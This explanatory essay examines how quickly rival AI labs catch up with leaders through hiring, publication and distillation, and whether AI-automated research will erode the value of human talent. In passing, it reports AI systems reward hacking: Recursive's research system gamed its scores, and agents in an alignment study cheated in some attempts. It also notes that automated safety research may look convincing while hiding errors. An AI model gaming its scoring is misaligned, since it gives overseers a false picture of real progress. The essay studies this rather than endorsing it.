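| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from Raschka | 95 days |
| ECI, compared with the closest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, using trend lines | 6.1 months |

The shortest lags come from tests that mostly involve coding and agents. scaling01 argues that such tests are prominent and easy to train for, and notes that Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks had no serious mathematics and no cybersecurity. Even staff at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier works, still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

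Testing models on questions that labs can't see is one way to check whether the labs have trained for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which is hard to reconcile with a catch-up time that keeps halving. The private and public benchmarks may also measure different skills, so training for tests might not account for the whole difference.

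Labs also use their models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public had nothing comparable until Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days later. If followers release their models as soon as they are ready, a delay like that would double a three-month lag. scaling01 thinks American labs' longer safety testing adds about a month.

All the lags so far measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A lab that has just taken the lead wants to know how long the follower will take to reach its new level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April launch, although Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was about five months. The forecast lag is longer because the American labs' scores had been rising faster. Moonshot may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner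 than forecast. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level on the Progress Index in November, about seven months after Mythos Preview launched, and Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have almost the same ECI scores.

### How rivals catch up

Hiring can pass on the most detail, including what failed, and it can happen before the leader has released anything. But Epoch AI notes that researchers move both ways between labs with a lot of compute and labs with less. The richer labs pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

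Publications reach every competitor at once and can help them even when important details are missing. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Publications can also help the leading companies. For example, OpenAI can use DeepSeek's published methods for making models cheaper to train and run.

Labs can discover a technique independently, without a leak, though the leader's announcement often helps them. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has shown that something works, others know that it is worth spending months and a lot of compute on it. Selling a model reveals that it is possible, even if the lab keeps its method secret.

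In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the leader's product becomes a source of training data. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

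Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation could matter a lot to labs short of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere, and the follower still has to run its own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning. Sequoia Capital similarly thinks distillation helps labs get from a good model to a near-frontier one faster, and credits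 much of the rest of Chinese labs' progress to their researchers, compute and training methods.

Distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the leader's model, so the leader can delay it by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the sales from that model. Distillation also transfers a model's current capabilities but not its makers' methods for improving it. Of the routes to catching up that Epoch AI considers, only a follower's own innovations also give it a chance of overtaking the leader.

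Nobody has measured how much of the catching up is due to each channel, and most followers probably use several at once.

### Did DeepSeek need OpenAI's staff?

DeepSeek is a useful test of whether a company can catch up with a leader without hiring the leader's people. In a June 2026 update to their study of DeepSeek's researchers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on the company's seven main papers and found affiliations for 271. Of those 271, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

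About 70 per cent of the 271 contributors had never had an American affiliation, and many of the 80 who had one held it only briefly. The original 2025 study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 per cent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

These numbers don't rule out the possibility that a few people carried important knowledge. The 80 were the most accomplished group in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had worked solely in China. In Collins's study of lasers, one visit to a working laboratory could be enough to pass on the necessary knowledge.

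But American affiliations are often with universities, and nobody would have learned how OpenAI built o1 by spending a year at one. Researchers who went home before OpenAI developed the model couldn't have brought the method with them. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is therefore good evidence that a capable team can narrow a lead without recruiting from the leader. DeepSeek may still have relied on OpenAI's work, since it could read the published research, knew from o1 that the approach worked, and may have trained on outputs from other companies' models.

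If OpenAI had kept all its employees, its lead over DeepSeek would probably have lasted only a little longer. Retaining staff does more to protect a lab's lead over nearby competitors that can hire them, such as Anthropic and Meta.

### How short-lived secrets can support a lasting lead

Suppose a lab finds improvements that let it get 10 per cent more from its compute every month, and a rival copies each improvement six months after the lab makes it. The rival is then always using the methods the leader had six months ago. If g is the leader's monthly improvement and d is the delay in months, the leader's advantage is:

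advantage = (1 + g)^d = 1.10^6 ≈ 1.77

The leader keeps getting about 1.77 times as much from each chip as its rival, even though none of its secrets lasts longer than six months. If it stops finding improvements, the rival catches up within six months.

Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). It also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

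The formula also shows why losing a secret has such a different effect from losing the people who find new ones. The table shows three possible setbacks for the same lab, which starts 1.77 times ahead. In the middle column, a departing researcher tells the rival everything and the rival can use it immediately, but the lab keeps improving by 10 per cent a month.

| Months later | Lab stops improving | Everything leaks, but the lab's pace holds | Nothing leaks, but the lab's pace falls to 5% a month |
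|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

The lab loses its whole lead immediately after the leak but has it back six months later, whereas the slowdown reduces the lead a little each month and the lab never recovers the difference. A lab should therefore worry more about a departure that slows its research than about one that only gives away what it already knows. The slowdown is also harder to notice, because the lab is still well ahead after two months.

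This example unrealistically assumes that the rival finds nothing itself. If the rival makes its own discoveries, worth 7 per cent a month, and the leader also copies those after six months, each lab has everything both knew six months ago plus its own work since. The leader's advantage then shrinks to (1.10/1.07)^6, or about 1.18. If the rival's researchers are equally productive, the advantage disappears, however brilliant both teams are. A lab's lead therefore depends on how much faster its researchers find improvements than its rivals' do, which is close to what a talent advantage means.

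Even a lab that improves much faster than its rival may not make up for a shortage of chips. If the lab becomes 10 per cent more efficient each month and the rival only copies, the lab would have to keep its secrets for about 24 months to cancel out a tenfold disadvantage in compute, assuming efficiency and compute are interchangeable.

No frontier lab has clearly kept up a faster pace than its rivals for long. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI score was rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's by 14. Yet the two companies were apparently level in late November. The longest-lasting gap, between closed and open-weight models, is what the blog Interconnects describes as "perpetual catch-up". But the labs behind open-weight models tend to have much less compute, as Epoch AI points out, so the gap isn't good evidence that talent makes a lead last.

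A lab that stays ahead through constant discovery also has to pay for research that its rivals will soon get for less. That can still be good business if customers pay enough for its model while it is the best. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue in the 15 months after it released Claude Code, even though open-weight models matched its flagship within about five months during that period.

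## Will AI that does research end the talent advantage?

A lab stays ahead only if its researchers find improvements faster than its rivals' do, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. This could make human researchers less valuable, because a lab short of good people could run more AI instead. But it could also make the best researchers more valuable, because each could direct far more work.

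### Will AI replace researchers or multiply their work?

Good researchers are expensive because few people can do their job. If an AI system could do it, a lab could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and rivals couldn't hire them away. Once every leading lab had such a system, talented employees would no longer give one lab an advantage over the others.

The opposite argument is that AI makes talent more valuable, because it takes over the coding and testing and leaves people to choose what to test. Suppose a lab tries 10 ideas a month, and 30 per cent of the ideas an excellent research lead picks work, compared with 20 per cent for an average lead. The excellent lead gives the lab one extra success a month. If AI agents let the lab try 100 ideas a month, she gives it 10 extra successes, and her judgement is worth ten times as much.

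That holds only while she picks better ideas than AI does. If an AI system's ideas also work 30 per cent of the time, she adds nothing, however many ideas the lab tries. Her value also won't rise much if the lab has no spare chips for more tests, as a low elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute implies.

### How much research AI does at the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for the top tenth.

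OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

A day of an agent's work isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's, because the agent may spend it on a mistake. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

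According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the company's codebase and could make training code run about 52 times faster. Neither figure measures research progress. METR's much more modest estimate, that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, is a better guide.

Even the newest models fall short on some ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Epoch AI doesn't train frontier models, though, so its tasks differ from those at labs that do.

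### Where AI already does well

AI does best at research where a computer can quickly score each attempt. In June 2026 the start-up Recursive Superintelligence published results from a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one (Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026)). The system set records on three public tests, and AI Engineer (2026) gives the figures:

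| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model on a fixed budget | 0.9372 (lower is better) | 0.9109 | Reaches the old result 1.3 times as fast |
| Train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | About 3 per cent less time |
| Write kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips | 0.699 (higher is better) | 0.754 | Closes 18 per cent of the gap to the estimated optimum |

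The three per cent gain was at least as large as the recent gains people had made on that record, which they had already improved 83 times. Recursive's system was prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, and Kahn reports that the company had to change how it scored the results. Recursive said the system worked especially well when a goal was "well-defined, measurable, and quick enough to evaluate many times." Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the most important question was whether AI could do the same where goals are harder to define and measure.

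Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with people in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults in small AI models that existing tests can measure, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and got a score.

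Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, proposed methods for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the faults, no human method improved all the safety scores without harming the model's general abilities.

The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five of them for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not including the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

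The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the talent argument. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of runs did about equally well. If experienced people mainly contribute a sense of which directions to pursue, the runs that started from their ideas should have done better.

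But people had already made the biggest choices, which were what to fix and how to measure success. They also had to guard against cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

The approach also worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to correct the ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The audit covered only those ten faults, so it doesn't show that an agent could replace all of Anthropic's alignment work.

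### Can AI choose the experiments?

Researchers call the ability to make good research choices "taste". *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. AI has recently become very good at the tactical part, at least on small problems.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems in areas such as choosing training data. The experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well each participant chose experiments and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

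They scored the models with a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needed / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert on each problem. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

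This is a serious problem for the talent argument, which depends on good researchers learning more from scarce compute. Opus 5.5 is also publicly available, so no single lab has exclusive access to this skill.

However, results on these problems were easier to measure than those of most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

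None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new idea, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the test doesn't show that people are more original. The best experts had better habits, though. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

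### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Strategic taste is much harder to test. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. A lab can't afford 150 full training runs, and it may wait a year to find out whether it chose well. When Google decided in 2025 not to prioritize coding, no benchmark could have scored the decision.

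One substitute is to ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. That is barely better than chance, because random guessing on only 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. None of the other models tested did clearly better than chance.

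The researchers often disagreed with each other, which weakens the case that judgement is safely human. Baig and colleagues report that the researchers initially agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs, which is close to a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The 77 per cent figure comes from pairs where one researcher also thought there was a large difference in quality.

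Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but the researchers also expected different techniques to work and weighed importance and novelty differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. A model could disagree with all ten researchers and still pick the better project. A few exceptional people at the frontier labs might also have much better judgement than these ten, who had six months to four years of experience.

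*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared models' proposals with the research that people went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025. The proposals often included the tasks and methods that appeared in 2026 papers, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared.

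In this study, the models were better at finding a research direction than at planning how to pursue it, which seems to contradict the good results of Jaffe and Sherburn's models on choosing experiments. The difference is probably that those models could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, while the models in this study had to write a whole plan without testing anything.

Models can also overrate research proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, identified only 5.4 per cent of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised the figure to 55.6 per cent, but the model then wrongly labelled about a quarter of the sound proposals as unsound.

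Bad judgement is dangerous for a lab when nobody notices it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. People who can spot such errors would be very valuable, but according to the paper, both humans and AI agents are likely to miss some.

### From people to models and compute

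If AI gets better at judging research, the advantage could pass from people to whichever lab has the best internal model and the most compute to run it. A model is easier to keep than a team because a researcher who resigns can't legally take the model with her, and the company keeps much of the gain that Coff expected key employees to claim.

A lab would benefit most from models it hasn't released, because rivals can't use those. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic's staff had a head start of 105 days, or about 3.45 months, with Claude Mythos Preview. If the same trend held in frontier research, a lab with that head start would choose experiments more efficiently than a rival using public models by a factor of:

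2^(3.45/3.0) ≈ 2.2

That would be like having more than twice as many chips. But the scores that models eventually reach on these problems, however much compute they use, have doubled only every 14.6 months. By that measure, the same head start would improve results by about 18 per cent. The closest rivals also have unreleased models, so a leading lab's advantage over them would be smaller still.

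If several labs have AI systems that are equally good at research, the lab with more chips can run more of them and test more of their ideas. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. This would favour Google and other rich companies, even if they lost many of their best people.

Anthropic's prospectus makes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. A prospectus is good evidence of what a company plans and fears, but it doesn't show that the plan will work.

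For now, people have to build the automated researchers, decide what they should work on and design tests they can't easily cheat. If each generation of AI then helps to build the next one faster, a lab that automates research a few months before its rivals could pull further ahead. Its lead would last long after the researchers who created that lead had left. But a shortage of chips could prevent this, and rivals could still hire those researchers before they finish the work.

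Investors are paying for teams that might automate research. GV announced in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the start-up had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Axios reported that Lilian Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. These deals show what investors and labs believe about talent, but those beliefs could be wrong.

### Is researchers' bargaining power about to fall?

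The evidence that researchers fear losing their bargaining power to AI is anecdotal. A financial adviser to wealthy technology workers told Axios that engineers with successful careers often ask, "What if that changes?" Remarks like this don't show how many researchers are worried, or whether they are right to be.

Labs still compete hard for these researchers, but that doesn't prove that talent will remain an advantage, because pay could reach a record shortly before it collapses. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year to a lab. It is worth $100 million in total if her skills stay scarce for ten years, but only $30 million if AI can replace her after three. Even in the second case, the lab might pay her far more than $10 million a year if her work could decide which lab automates research first.

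A researcher who expects AI to automate research should want cash now or shares that vest quickly, because the lab may not need her by the fourth year of a four-year award. This expectation could therefore make researchers harder to keep several years before automation makes them easier to replace.

Junior researchers would probably lose bargaining power first. OpenAI's "research intern" does the kind of well-defined task that labs give new staff. People often develop judgement by doing such tasks alongside experienced colleagues, so if labs stop hiring beginners before AI can choose research directions well, good research leads could become even scarcer.
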